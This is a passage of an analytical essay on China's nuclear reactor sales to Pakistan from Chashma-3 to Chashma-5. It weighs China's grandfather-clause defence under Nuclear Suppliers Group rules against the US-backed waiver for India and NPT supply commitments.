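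Pakistan's Herald magazine later described this more strongly, as a proposal for a matching exemption for Pakistan that met "more incredulity than support". Varadarajan's version is probably more accurate, because he spoke to participants within days. Either way, this was the closest China came to asking the group for permission to supply Pakistan, and the response was clearly unfavourable. China did not make its consent to the Indian waiver conditional on a more favourable response.

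That evening the Chinese delegates asked for an adjournment, saying they needed instructions from Beijing. Other delegates doubted this, since it was already eight in the morning in Beijing by the time the meeting broke up. Around midnight the two senior Chinese diplomats left the main room, while a junior colleague stayed. Bush then reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao, and on the morning of 6 September China told India directly that it would join the consensus. Srivastava reported that the Chinese stayed away from the final session, but Kimball and Varadarajan list China among the governments that made statements there.

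Lewis wondered what the United States had traded for China's cooperation. If Bush had promised to tolerate more reactor sales to Pakistan, those sales would have been part of an explicit bargain, but the evidence is against such a promise. Seven weeks later, the American ambassador told a Chinese vice foreign minister that supporting two more reactors at Chashma would violate China's commitments to the group, according to the U.S. Embassy Beijing's *VFM He Yafei and Ambassador Discuss Financial Situation* (2008).

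A diplomat from one of the six thought China had hoped that delays would make India walk away and that the six would be blamed. A European from outside the group thought the Chinese were mostly annoyed that the Americans had not consulted them. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said he was "shocked" by reports of obstruction. China seems to have preferred either no waiver or a wider one, but not strongly enough to oppose the United States and India alone. On 8 September its foreign ministry said that all countries had the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Oneindia's *All countries have right to peaceful uses of 'N' energy* (2008) took this as an attempt to soothe India, but China could use the same statement equally well to defend sales to Pakistan.

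### Pakistan's claim to the same terms

The suppliers' rules had treated India and Pakistan alike, and Pakistan asked why the group should not lift its main condition for Pakistan as it had for India. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, wrote that Pakistan was demanding equal treatment. Pakistan was also blocking negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end production of bomb material, and cited the US–India deal and the waiver as its grounds.

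Pakistan's leaders began responding to the US–India deal long before the waiver. Pervez Musharraf, then president, visited Beijing in February 2006, a week before Bush went to India, and concluded agreements that included nuclear power plants, according to China Brief's *China Responds to the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*. Back in Islamabad, he told reporters that "we have substitutes". He also said that Pakistan "cannot remain oblivious to the changes evolving in the region", which Einhorn quoted to the Senate in connection with Pakistan's weapons.

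Musharraf was mixing two complaints, that India would get power stations Pakistan could not buy and that imported fuel would let India save its own scarce uranium for bombs. A Chinese power reactor under safeguards addresses the first complaint but does little about the second.

Pakistan could have offered much of what India did. Its imported power reactors were already under safeguards, and it had passed a new export control law in 2004. But Bush refused Pakistan a similar deal, telling Musharraf in Islamabad in March 2006 that India and Pakistan had different needs and different histories.

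The main difference between India's and Pakistan's nuclear histories was the smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The network had supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and was exposed in 2004, a year before Bush's offer to India. Gary Ackerman, the congressman who had pressed Wolf about the Chashma-2 contract, defended the India deal at a hearing in October 2005 by saying that India had kept its technology out of the wrong hands for 30 years (House Committee on International Relations, *The U.S.-India Global Partnership*, 2006).

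India had broken promises to Canada and the United States with its 1974 nuclear explosion, and Einhorn noted that Washington had punished Indian entities for sensitive assistance to Iraq, Libya and Iran. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group exists to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and Pakistan's A. Q. Khan had given several countries the means to make them. Refusing Pakistan the same deal was therefore defensible on its record alone. Pakistan would probably have been refused even with a better record, though, because the deal with India may have been partly intended to build up a counterweight to China.

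### One country or common criteria

At the same hearing, Howard Berman, a Democrat from California, suggested that instead of waiving the law for India, Congress could write neutral provisions for any country that met "very tough and rigorous conditions". He suggested requiring an end to production of bomb material, a moratorium on nuclear tests, separate civilian and military plants, and strong export controls.

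India would not meet the first condition, that it stop producing bomb material, so Berman's criteria would have excluded the country they were meant to help. Without that condition, Pakistan might eventually have qualified. Naming India avoided this problem and let the suppliers judge each later applicant separately. Supporters of the deal also argued that the realistic alternative was no restraint on India at all. Srivastava said that asking India to join the NPT was a dead end, because the treaty could not admit it as a nuclear-weapon state and India would not disarm. Rice told senators that it was better to have India "most of the way in rather than all the way out".

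Opponents thought the favouritism would be harmful. Einhorn warned that American policy would look "selective and self-serving", and that other governments would treat the rules as optional. He still accepted that some change for India was justified, but wanted Congress to narrow it by excluding sensitive technologies. Squassoni would have supplied India only if it conducted no further nuclear tests, kept its other promises and stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and would have banned transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

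Berman's idea was somewhat different. In Vienna, too, the six governments that cared most about the rules asked for conditions on India, then helped to reject language that could have led to exemptions for other countries. They had good reason, since the next applicant would have been Pakistan, soon after A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling was exposed. But the rejection left Pakistan with no list of conditions it could meet to qualify. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began considering common criteria only years later, after India and Pakistan had applied to join.

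### Warnings that other suppliers would follow

The earliest clear forecast came from China's People's Daily, which wrote in October 2005 that other nuclear suppliers had partners of their own and "good reasons to copy what the United States did". It predicted a "domino effect". China Brief dates the article to 26 October, and Rediff also reported it. The article named no supplier, but China was an obvious candidate, which makes the forecast hard to use as evidence. The party newspaper may have been analysing American policy, threatening a response, or preparing an excuse for sales China already wanted to make.

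At the House hearing that month, Ted Poe, a Republican from Texas, warned that "a long line of other countries" would expect the same exemption. He was talking about buyers, who can achieve little unless a supplier agrees to sell to them. In 2006, China Brief suggested that China might increase nuclear supply to India's neighbours, and cited news reports that China and Pakistan were negotiating over six to eight reactors.

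Einhorn gave the fullest version of this argument to the Senate on 26 April 2006. He said that if the United States bent rules that no longer suited it, others could be expected to "follow suit", and that some already had. Russia, which had said a year earlier that its commitments prevented it from fuelling India's Tarapur reactors, had now sent the fuel. He also said it was "not by coincidence" that China and Pakistan had begun discussing more reactors soon after the US–India deal. He did not know whether they would wait for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's approval.

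His Russian example is suggestive, because Russia had changed its mind within a year. But Russia had no American deal to copy when it fuelled Tarapur in 2001. His only evidence about China was the timing, and the Chashma-2 contract predated the deal.

On the day of the waiver, Kimball instead predicted that Pakistan would respond to India's extra uranium by making more bomb material itself, which it could do without a new reactor from China. Rice had expected the group to refuse to let China supply any more power reactors to Pakistan.

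## Chashma-3 and Chashma-4

Rice told senators in 2006 that China would need the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to sell Pakistan another power reactor, but China never asked for it. In October 2008, a month after the group granted India its waiver, China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma, according to Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress. Chinese officials said almost nothing about the sale in public for nearly two years, then said that a 2003 agreement covered it.

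### How the sale became public

Most of the early news came from companies. In March 2009 a Shanghai design institute announced that it was working on Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, according to World Nuclear News' *China discusses nuclear with Belarus, Pakistan* (2010). The two governments agreed on financing in February 2010. AFP's *China to build two nuclear reactors in Pakistan* (2010) reported that the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that oversees China's civilian and military nuclear programmes, posted a notice of the agreement on its website on 1 March.

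The terms favoured Pakistan. A Pakistani newspaper cited by World Nuclear News put the price at $1.912 billion and said that China would lend 82 percent of it, or about $1.57 billion, at low interest. According to Sharad Joshi's analysis for NTI, Pakistani officials said the deal could not have gone ahead without generous financing. The price is uncertain, since The Washington Times (2010) later gave it as $2.4 billion.

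In March 2010 Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment visited a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing. A panel put up by a CNNC subsidiary listed two new reactors at Chashma among the projects the company expected to work on until 2015. Until then, Hibbs wrote, there had been only rumours and unconfirmed claims by officials in Islamabad. The Financial Times reported the sale at the end of April. AFP's summary of that story gave the capacity of each reactor as 650 megawatts, but that is roughly the capacity of the two together.

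On 8 June two Chinese companies signed a contract in Shanghai to cooperate on building the reactors. One of them announced the contract on its website, but Chinese media gave it little coverage, according to Reuters' *China firms join controversial nuclear push* (2010). The Washington Times (2010) reported that CNNC removed its notice about the financing after people began to ask about the deal.

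Hibbs thought that the Chinese government was timing its announcement. It had made none before the end of the NPT's review conference in May, at which several governments called the US–India deal a dangerous precedent. The next obvious occasion was the annual plenary of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in Christchurch, New Zealand, from 21 to 25 June 2010.

Chashma was not on the formal agenda there, according to Arms Control Today's *NSG Makes Little Headway at Meeting*, but ten governments asked China to explain the deal. Chinese officials read a short statement that all of China's current and future nuclear trade would comply with its commitments to the NPT and the group, but they did not confirm the sale. Hibbs said in a Carnegie Endowment account that this left all of China's options open, including never delivering the reactors. Many at the meeting nevertheless took the statement as a hint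 that China considered the sale exempt. The group's public statement mentioned only "briefings on developments concerning non-NSG states".

China's foreign ministry confirmed the project on 21 September. Its spokeswoman, Jiang Yu, said the project was "based on an agreement signed between the two countries in 2003" and that China had invited the IAEA to apply safeguards, as Buckley (2010) reported in *China confirms two nuclear reactors for Pakistan*. CNNC had said a day earlier that it was also discussing a one-gigawatt reactor with Pakistan. Jiang said she did not know about this and told reporters to ask the company.

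The IAEA's board approved safeguards for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 on 8 March 2011, and Pakistan and the agency signed the agreement in Vienna on 15 April. Construction of Chashma-3 had already begun in May when the suppliers met again to discuss it, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands on 23 and 24 June. The United States and European governments expressed concern and asked for more information. China replied briefly that the old agreement covered both reactors "and that is as far as they feel they need to go", according to a diplomat quoted in Reuters' *West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties* (2011). The group's statement after the meeting did not mention Chashma.

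Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 have been running since 2017. Pakistan's foreign ministry, cited by Nuclear Engineering International, says the country's six reactors produced 18.3 percent of its electricity over a recent year. If the two units run about as much as the others, together they supply around 3.5 percent of the country's electricity.

### China's grandfather claim at its strongest

Jiang's sentence about 2003 is most of what China has said publicly about its legal position. Testing that position fairly requires a fuller argument, which can be built from the wording of the grandfather clause.

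The clause exempts "agreements or contracts" that a supplier drew up before it joined. A contract is normally a deal for particular goods, so the suppliers would not have needed the word "agreements" if they had meant to protect only such deals. That word ordinarily includes the broader documents that governments sign before their companies negotiate prices. The clause also does not require an agreement to list each reactor or specify how many it covers. In March 2004 the group tried and failed to clarify this wording. It admitted China two months later, so the members knew how loose the clause was when they let China rely on it.

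China could also point to Chashma-2 as a precedent. Horner reports in *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead* that China justified that reactor in 2004 by saying its existing agreement with Pakistan covered it, and that by several accounts the group accepted this. Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 are at the same site, come from the same supplier and are only slightly larger, so China could argue that the agreement covered them too.

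Russia had gone at least as far in India. It based its sale of the Kudankulam reactors on the 1988 agreement, which Fred McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* describes as a general legal framework with no commitment to supply anything. The United States and others complained, but Russia built the reactors and stayed in the group. China could reasonably ask why the members should read the clause more strictly for China than they had for Russia. Finally, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 would be under IAEA safeguards, as the NPT requires.

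### Problems with the claim

These precedents are weaker than they appear. China signed the contract for Chashma-2 in early May 2004, before it joined the group, so that reactor qualified by the date of its own contract, regardless of any older agreement. McGoldrick considered even the claim for Chashma-2 dubious because the older agreement reportedly did not commit China to supply reactors at Chashma, but the signed contract was itself a commitment. Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 have no contract that old. Their design contract dates from April 2009 and their financing from 2010.

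The comparison with Russia fails for a similar reason. However vague its terms, the 1988 deal was for two reactors of a stated size at Kudankulam, and Russia built those two. It waited until India had its waiver before going ahead with four more at the same site. Russia stretched the clause to cover a named project whose terms had changed, but China needed it to cover projects that, as far as other governments knew, nobody had named.

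Accounts differ on which agreement it was. Ashley Tellis, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in July 2010 that China was privately citing a contract from the 1980s. This may refer to China's original promise of Chashma-1, which NonPro Archive's *Page 292 from FCO 177-540* (2023), a summary of a British government file, dates to 1989. McGoldrick says that China told the group in 2004 about a 1991 cooperation agreement. Shortly before the Christchurch meeting, Asia Times (2010) quoted Hibbs referring to a 2004 cooperation agreement, while Jiang gave the date as 2003.

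The differing dates are weak evidence against China. Most come from Western analysts repeating what they had heard, so China may never have changed its account. An agreement from any of those years could also predate China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2004.

The date matters mainly because it limits what the document could have covered. In 1991 China was only agreeing to build its first power reactor in Pakistan, and it is hard to believe that the two governments were already committing themselves to a fourth. They could have done so by 2003. But that autumn Chinese officials in Vienna were asking American diplomats how the grandfather clause worked. If China wanted to protect two more reactors, it had the motive and the opportunity to write them into an agreement and report them to the group a few months later, but the list that Rice described to the Senate does not include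 them.

Joshi cites a leaked American cable from 2006 in which a Chinese foreign ministry official calls reports of an agreement for two more reactors baseless and says that China will respect its obligations as a member of the group. He may only have meant that nobody had signed a contract yet. Still, if a 2003 agreement had already settled the legal question, this was a natural time to mention it.

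Whether a framework agreement can cover reactors it does not name depends on the purpose of the grandfather clause. Suppliers presumably exempted old deals so that the new condition would not force them to break existing promises. A framework agreement usually sets the terms on which two countries may trade, such as peaceful use and inspections, and leaves the promises to later contracts. If China had not promised Chashma-3 to Pakistan before joining, refusing to build it would not have broken a promise.

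The broad reading also has no obvious limit. Any supplier with an old cooperation agreement could keep adding reactors for as long as the agreement lasted, and the 1992 condition would bind only suppliers that had no such agreement with the buyer. Letting suppliers use old agreements for new plants decades later also seems inconsistent with the guidelines' instruction to seek full-scope safeguards under those agreements as early as possible.

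A framework agreement could contain something firmer, such as a commitment to build up to four units at Chashma. A commitment like that, dating from 2003, would have given China a good case. China could have shown the passage to the group in confidence, as it had done with its list of existing projects in 2004. Commercial secrecy would have been little obstacle, since stating the number of reactors need not reveal a price. But the State Department told Horner in March 2011 that it had asked China to present the scope and details of its cooperation to the group, and that China had not yet done so.

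China's claim is probably wrong, but the wording of the clause does not rule it out, and nobody can refute it without seeing the 2003 agreement. Lantos warned in 2004 that China might justify later sales as "follow on contracts", which is close to what happened.

### The American objection and Tellis's three contrasts

The Obama administration objected cautiously. Noel Clay, a State Department spokesman, said at the end of June 2010 that the new reactors appeared to go beyond the cooperation that the group had grandfathered when it admitted China. If so, he said, the sale needed a specific exception, approved by consensus, like the one for India. Robert Blake, the assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, had said much the same in Beijing in May, according to Kan.

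Three weeks later, on 22 July, Vann Van Diepen, the acting assistant secretary responsible for nonproliferation, told a House hearing that the United States would vote against the exception it was telling China to apply for. "By definition, we do not support any activity that goes against the guidelines," he said. That principle is hard to reconcile with the waiver the United States had obtained for India, because every waiver permits something that goes against the guidelines.

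The United States took a softer line with Pakistan. In the same week, Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, told Pakistani journalists that the United States would work with their government on civil nuclear energy, and added that "it took years to do it with India". A senior official then said that nuclear power was a possibility "in the abstract", and that Pakistan would first have to do a lot because of A. Q. Khan's smuggling. Henry Sokolski, who ran a nonproliferation centre in Washington, suspected that the administration was blocking China to control the terms of a Chinese sale, but the administration never set any terms.

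Tellis, who had advised the State Department during the negotiations with India, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear “Deal”* (2010) that the two deals differ in three ways. The United States and India exposed their terms to public debate, while China and Pakistan made a secret agreement. China dismissed its obligations by privately claiming that an old contract covered the sale. And the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a waiver, while China bypassed the group. He wanted Washington to lead international opposition to the sale unless China first secured an exemption.

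Tellis is right that the 2003 agreement was secret, but he overstates the contrast with the Indian waiver. Chinese companies announced their work on their own websites, and reactor sellers seldom publish their contracts. The Indian waiver also involved private understandings, reportedly including one about enrichment equipment. Still, anyone can read the waiver itself and check what it allows, while outsiders could not check the 2003 agreement, on which the whole legal case for Chashma-3 depended.

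His point about the waiver is stronger. When the United States asked the group for a waiver, opponents of the deal won some language on consultation and a public Indian statement on nuclear testing. China's method gave other members no say. But the United States asked because it expected to win, and it won partly by pressuring the holdouts. Following the procedure was much easier for Washington than it would have been for Beijing, after almost every member had rejected China's attempt in 2008 to keep open the possibility of exemptions for "other states".

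The India waiver followed the more respectful procedure, but it also changed the rule more. It let every supplier sell to India, with no limit on the number of reactors, while China was claiming an exemption for two 340-megawatt reactors. Tellis could answer that members can see and contain an exception they have agreed to, while a secret one may grow.

Many people in China saw the American objection as a double standard. At a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the China specialist Lora Saalman said that the exceptionalism of the US–India agreement had drawn a great deal of criticism in China, and one Chinese expert suggested that the United States should lead by example. Hibbs had some sympathy with this view. He wrote that China could have blocked the waiver for India but did not, so it could reasonably expect reciprocity from the United States, which had started changing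 the rules.

The complaint is a good reply to Van Diepen, who spoke as if his government never supported exceptions. It does not support China's legal claim, because an unfair waiver for India cannot add a reactor to a 2003 agreement. China also would not have needed India's waiver to justify Chashma-3 if it had been entitled to build the reactor all along. Jiang's statement in September did not mention India, although Joshi says that other Chinese officials cited the India deal to defend the sale.

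### Why the grandfather claim was the cheapest option

After the Christchurch meeting, Hibbs said China could delay the reactors indefinitely, export them under the grandfather clause, seek an exemption like India's, or ignore the guidelines on the grounds that they are voluntary.

Delaying the two reactors would have pleased Washington and deprived Pakistan of little electricity in the short run. Pakistan had less than 20,000 megawatts of generating capacity and was adding a million grid connections a year, but no new reactor was likely to operate until near the end of the decade. Hibbs thought that Pakistan had quicker ways to improve its supply, and in 2011 he and his colleagues at Carnegie estimated that the two reactors would cover only about 20 percent of the shortfall. The political damage would have been greater, because Pakistan was demanding the same treatment as India. China would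 have appeared to withdraw a promise to its partner under American pressure, just as American, French, Japanese and Russian companies prepared to sell to India.

An exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have been the best outcome for Pakistan, since it could have allowed every supplier to sell to the country. But any of the other 45 members could block it, and the United States had said it would. The states that resisted India's exemption in 2008 would have asked for conditions on nuclear testing and bomb material that Pakistan was unlikely to accept. By applying, China would also have conceded that it needed permission, which would have made the grandfather clause much harder to invoke if the group refused.

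China could have supplied the reactors without the grandfather claim by openly ignoring the guidelines, because the group had no way to punish it. Even critics of the sale opposed expelling China because, as Hibbs pointed out, a China outside the group would be free to ignore other exporters' concerns and might sell far more dangerous technology. But openly ignoring the guidelines would have amounted to announcing that members may disregard the rules when they like, and other members could have cited this when China wanted the rules enforced against someone else. With the grandfather claim, China lost only some credibility, and only with governments that did not believe the claim.

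The grandfather claim also suited many of those governments. Hibbs reported that some members preferred it because it would spare them a long debate about the guidelines and individual pressure from China. They had been through a similar debate and similar pressure over India two years before. Nobody had to vote, and the group did not have to grant a second formal exception so soon after the first. Members who disagreed could say so in a closed meeting and leave the written rule unchanged. Hibbs said before the Christchurch meeting that some members considered this the least damaging outcome, although the claim might not be credible.

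A year later he thought the group was drifting towards a policy of "don't ask, don't tell", which would damage its credibility. He was probably right, but the members chose an option whose damage was easy to put off, and the alternatives would have hurt the group's credibility too. A waiver for Pakistan would have rewarded the country that Khan had made notorious, and open defiance would have shown that the guidelines could not restrain a large supplier.

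### Objection in one body and approval in another

The United States opposed the sale in the Nuclear Suppliers Group but supported the safeguards agreement for the same two reactors at the IAEA. A State Department official told Horner that safeguards agreements give greater assurance that nobody is diverting civilian activities to other purposes, and that the suppliers' group was the right place to discuss the transfer itself.

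The IAEA's board unanimously approved the safeguards agreement for the two reactors, and an IAEA official called it only a technical matter, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors*. The approval was consistent with the board's role, which was to decide how inspectors would watch the reactors, and with its rules, which do not prohibit sales to countries outside the NPT. A refusal might have delayed the project, but if China had gone ahead anyway, the reactors would have had no inspectors. Refusing would also have set a bad precedent for an agency that wants countries to put more plants under safeguards.

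India was on the board and did not object either. It had asked China for "clarity and transparency" about the sale, according to Joshi. In December 2010 a minister told parliament that India had clearly conveyed its concerns (Ministry of External Affairs, *Q.3282 Nuclear plants by China in Pakistan*, 2010). Some Indian analysts thought that reactors under safeguards would add little to Pakistan's arsenal, which depends on the Kahuta enrichment plant, the Khushab reactors and the country's stock of uranium.

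The American approach allowed China to use the IAEA's involvement to defend the sale. When asked about the suppliers' rules, Chinese officials said the reactors would be under IAEA supervision, which was true but did not address the objection. Washington did not visibly press the objection anywhere else. Kan notes that briefings on Barack Obama's meeting with Hu Jintao in April 2010 did not mention the dispute, and that American officials did not raise it publicly at their annual dialogue with China in May 2011. When Blake repeated the objection in Beijing in March 2011, he also stressed that the United States supported Pakistan's energy development.

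Washington had other priorities with China, which Hibbs listed in June 2010 as support for Security Council sanctions on Iran, more pressure on North Korea, and a stronger currency. China voted for the Iran sanctions that same month. Joshi adds that the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and thinks this probably explains much of its restraint. No evidence has emerged of an explicit trade. Blake objected to the reactors before the Iran vote and Van Diepen after it, so the administration did not stay silent in exchange for the vote. It seems more likely that officials could press China on only so many issues and decided not to press hard over two power reactors under inspection, especially when they doubted that they could stop them.

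The United States enforced its own export law. In December 2010 the Shanghai trading subsidiary of PPG, an American paint manufacturer, pleaded guilty to illegally sending high-performance coatings through China to Chashma-2. A Chinese construction company pleaded guilty in a related case two years later. American prosecutors could act because the coatings came from the United States, but they had no comparable power over a reactor that China designed, financed and built.

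### Proposals to attach conditions

Several people accepted that China would probably build the reactors and sought concessions in return. In June 2010 Hibbs suggested that China and Pakistan could clear the way for talks in Geneva, which Pakistan was blocking, on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. More modestly, he suggested they could work together on the security of Pakistan's nuclear sites. After the Christchurch meeting, he also suggested that Pakistan declare a moratorium on nuclear tests and that China cooperate with the United States on nuclear security in Pakistan.

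By March 2011 diplomats were discussing smaller requests. A European diplomat told Horner that the group could press China to promise, more explicitly than it had in 2004, not to make further sales outside the guidelines. John Carlson, formerly Australia's chief safeguards official, suggested persuading China to insist on high standards of safety and physical protection. Henk Cor van der Kwast, a Dutch foreign ministry official, raised the possibility of a Chinese declaration similar to the one India had made in 2008. McGoldrick argued instead that the members should unanimously press China to seek an exemption and then reject the request because of Pakistan's record.

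Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich (2011) made the most ambitious proposal in *A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan*, published just before the Noordwijk meeting. They wanted the group to set criteria by which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civil nuclear trade, much as Berman had suggested to Congress in 2005. The Fukushima accident that March had led China to review its reactor plans, and they hoped China would use the pause to reconsider selling Pakistan a design it would probably abandon at home.

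Unlike the other proposals, theirs offered China something. Foreign companies would license modern reactor technology to China, which could then expect to earn more by exporting reactors globally than by selling older models to Pakistan. This addressed the main weakness of the demands for conditions. Members can set conditions when a government needs their consent for a waiver, but China said it needed no consent, so they had nothing to offer it in exchange. But companies would have had to share valuable technology with a future competitor, and Hibbs expected defenders of the NPT to fiercely oppose any route by which Pakistan could qualify.

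None of the proposals stopped or visibly changed the sale. According to Joshi, Pakistan did not drop its opposition to the treaty talks in return for the reactors. China offered no new conditions at Noordwijk. One diplomat there told Reuters that accepting Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 was "possibly a price worth paying" if China promised they would be the last reactors for which it claimed an exemption. China made no such promise, and CNNC had said nine months earlier that it was negotiating a larger reactor.

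## Karachi-2, Karachi-3 and Chashma-5

On 18 February 2013, less than two years after the Noordwijk meeting, the heads of CNNC and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission signed an initial agreement for a much larger reactor, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*.

### From one reactor at Chashma to two at Karachi

The first reports, in March 2013, described a single 1,000-megawatt reactor at Chashma. By October the deal was for two 1,100-megawatt reactors on the coast near Karachi, at a price of $9.6 billion. A Pakistani official told the Wall Street Journal why his government had kept quiet: "I fear dirty hands will start their spoiling work."

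The two sides were still negotiating in September, when Mark Hibbs (2013) wrote in *Pakistan's Next Chinese Reactor* that officials at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had told him the deal was pending. He had heard that a single reactor might cost about $4 billion, which he noted was no bargain, since his Pakistani contacts put Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 at $750 million each. At those prices, the new reactor would cost nearly twice as much per megawatt.

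Pakistan wanted a discount because nobody had yet built an ACP-1000, the design CNNC later developed into the Hualong One. Hibbs thought Pakistan could also point out that it might be China's only foreign customer for a while, especially if France claimed rights to the design. China could reply that Pakistan had no other supplier. In the end China lent most of the money. Curtis's *U.S. Should Press China to Abide by NSG Rules* (2013) cited reports of a soft loan for 80 percent of the cost. Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* later put the Chinese assistance at $6.5 billion, or about two-thirds of $9.6 billion.

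### A new design, a larger size and another site

China justified Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 partly by their similarity to the first two reactors at the same site. Karachi-2 and Karachi-3 are more than three times as large as any of those four and are about 1,000 kilometres from Chashma. China had not yet built an ACP-1000 at home in 2013, so it is very unlikely to have promised Pakistan that design in 2003.

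China and Pakistan were still deciding what size of reactors to build after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, a November 2013 analysis from IDSA, a defence institute in Delhi, Pakistan's 2005 energy plan included two 600-megawatt reactors. In 2006 China said it could not supply them because of intellectual property rights, and offered 1,000-megawatt reactors of its own design instead. An older document may have left the size open, but if so, it did not commit China to the reactors that China eventually sold.

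China's best remaining argument is that an old agreement covers nuclear power in general. IDSA identifies a possible one, a cooperation agreement that China and Pakistan signed on 15 September 1986, with no expiry date. The agreement lists the design, construction and operation of power reactors among the fields that cooperation "may include", and it provides for the supply of equipment. If it covers nuclear power in general, a reactor's size and location make no difference.

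The safeguards agreement between the IAEA and Pakistan for the two Karachi reactors, which the IAEA published in 2017, gives this some support. It describes the sale as made under "an arrangement under the Co-operation Agreement". It does not date the cooperation agreement, but it uses the same title as the 1986 one. China and Pakistan may therefore have treated Karachi as the latest use of a general agreement that was already 27 years old.

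But "may include" permits cooperation without promising a reactor, so refusing to build at Karachi would not have broken the 1986 agreement. The argument also makes China's earlier defence harder to understand, because if the 1986 agreement was enough, China did not need to cite one from 2003 for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. If the 2003 agreement did specify those two reactors, it probably did not also cover two larger ones at another site. The Hindu reported that even some strategic analysts in Beijing privately admitted that Karachi was far harder to justify.

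### What China said in public

In 2010 the Chinese foreign ministry referred to the 2003 agreement when it confirmed Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. Its spokespeople were less specific about the later sales. In March 2013 Hong Lei said that cooperation with Pakistan "does not violate relevant norms of the NSG", and mentioned its peaceful purpose and IAEA safeguards, according to Firstpost's *China defends deal to build 1000 MW nuclear plant for Pak* (2013). In October Hua Chunying called the cooperation consistent with both countries' international responsibility, according to Rediff's *China defends plans to build reactors in Pakistan* (2013). After Pakistan inaugurated the Karachi project, she said it would also help relieve the country's power shortage.

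None of these answers mentions an agreement, but China does not seem to have dropped the grandfather claim. Hibbs wrote in *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* (December 2013) that China still relied on a bilateral agreement from before 2004. The Arms Control Association, quoted in the Deccan Chronicle, attributed the same defence to China in 2016 and traced it to 2003. Hua replied to the association that the sales accorded with the group's principles.

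China's conclusion had not changed, but its public explanation was vaguer. Its main argument was now safeguards, which had been a supporting point in 2010. Safeguards on the reactors satisfy the NPT's article on exports but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group's requirement for full-scope safeguards.

### The 2010 Review Conference

As a party to the NPT, China had also accepted a commitment on nuclear supply. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2010), from the parties' review of the treaty that May, recalls their 1995 decision on "new supply arrangements" for nuclear material and equipment. Before agreeing to supply a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status, exporters should require "acceptance of the comprehensive IAEA safeguards", also called full-scope safeguards, as "a necessary precondition". They should also require a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons.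 Pakistan meets neither condition.

China might object that it never agreed to this passage, which comes from the document's review of the treaty. According to a footnote, the conference's president is responsible for that review. *2010 Review Conference of the nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* (2017), an analysis published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, also distinguishes the review from the action plan, which the parties did adopt by consensus.

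The objection does little to help China, because the action plan reaffirms the 1995 decision and singles out several of its paragraphs, including the one on new supply. Action 35 urges parties to ensure that their nuclear exports fully conform to that decision. China has a better case under Action 37, which only encourages exporters to consider whether a buyer has brought IAEA safeguards obligations into force, as Pakistan has for particular reactors.

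Whether the condition applies to Karachi depends on what counts as new. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts old "agreements or contracts", so China can argue that everything under an old cooperation agreement is exempt. But the NPT conference referred to supply arrangements, and the safeguards agreement for Karachi uses the word "arrangement" for the sale itself, not for the broader cooperation agreement. China and Pakistan arranged this sale in 2013, so on an ordinary reading it is a new supply arrangement, even if the cooperation agreement dates from 1986.

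This language is a political commitment rather than a treaty obligation. The United States, France and Russia cannot easily hold China to the 1995 decision while they seek or carry out reactor sales in India, which has not accepted comprehensive safeguards either. But NPT parties outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no vote on India's waiver, so China cannot answer their objections by pointing to those sales. Hibbs wrote that nearly all the treaty's parties considered China's expanding trade with Pakistan inconsistent with its commitments.

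### Chashma-5

The next reactor was Chashma-5, a 1,200-megawatt Hualong One. China and Pakistan had signed a cooperation agreement for it in 2017, but they signed the construction contract in mid-2023, less than a month before the groundbreaking ceremony on 14 July, according to Nezavisen Vesnik, a Macedonian newspaper that relayed American reports. That was 19 years after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The location at Chashma does little to support the grandfather claim, since the reactor is larger than the earlier ones there.

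Pakistan's nuclear regulator then licensed construction, and builders poured the first concrete on 30 December 2024 (Business Recorder, *1,200MW electricity*). The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the reactor on 4 March 2026. Less than three and a half years after the groundbreaking, Shehbaz Sharif, the prime minister, and Asim Munir, the army chief, attended a ceremony to place the dome over the reactor building. Sharif said the work was ahead of schedule (Gulf News, *Chashma-5 reaches major construction milestone ahead of schedule with Chinese support*). Pakistan expects the reactor to start generating electricity in September 2030.

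The published costs differ by well over a billion dollars:

| Source | Date | Cost of Chashma-5 |
|---|---|---|
| VOA | July 2023 | at least $3.5 billion |
| The Media Line's *Pakistan Breaks Ground on $3.7B Chashma-5 Nuclear Project With China’s Aid* | December 2024 | $3.7 billion |
| Nuclear Engineering International | March 2026 | about $4.8 billion |
| Business Recorder (headline) | undated | $5 billion |

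Nobody has published a breakdown that would reconcile these figures. The lower ones may cover only the construction contract, and the higher ones may add fuel, interest and work by Pakistani firms. Exchange rates could also matter if some reporters converted a budget in rupees, and the cost may have risen. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chinese credit will cover most of the cost, so the difference affects how much Pakistan will owe.

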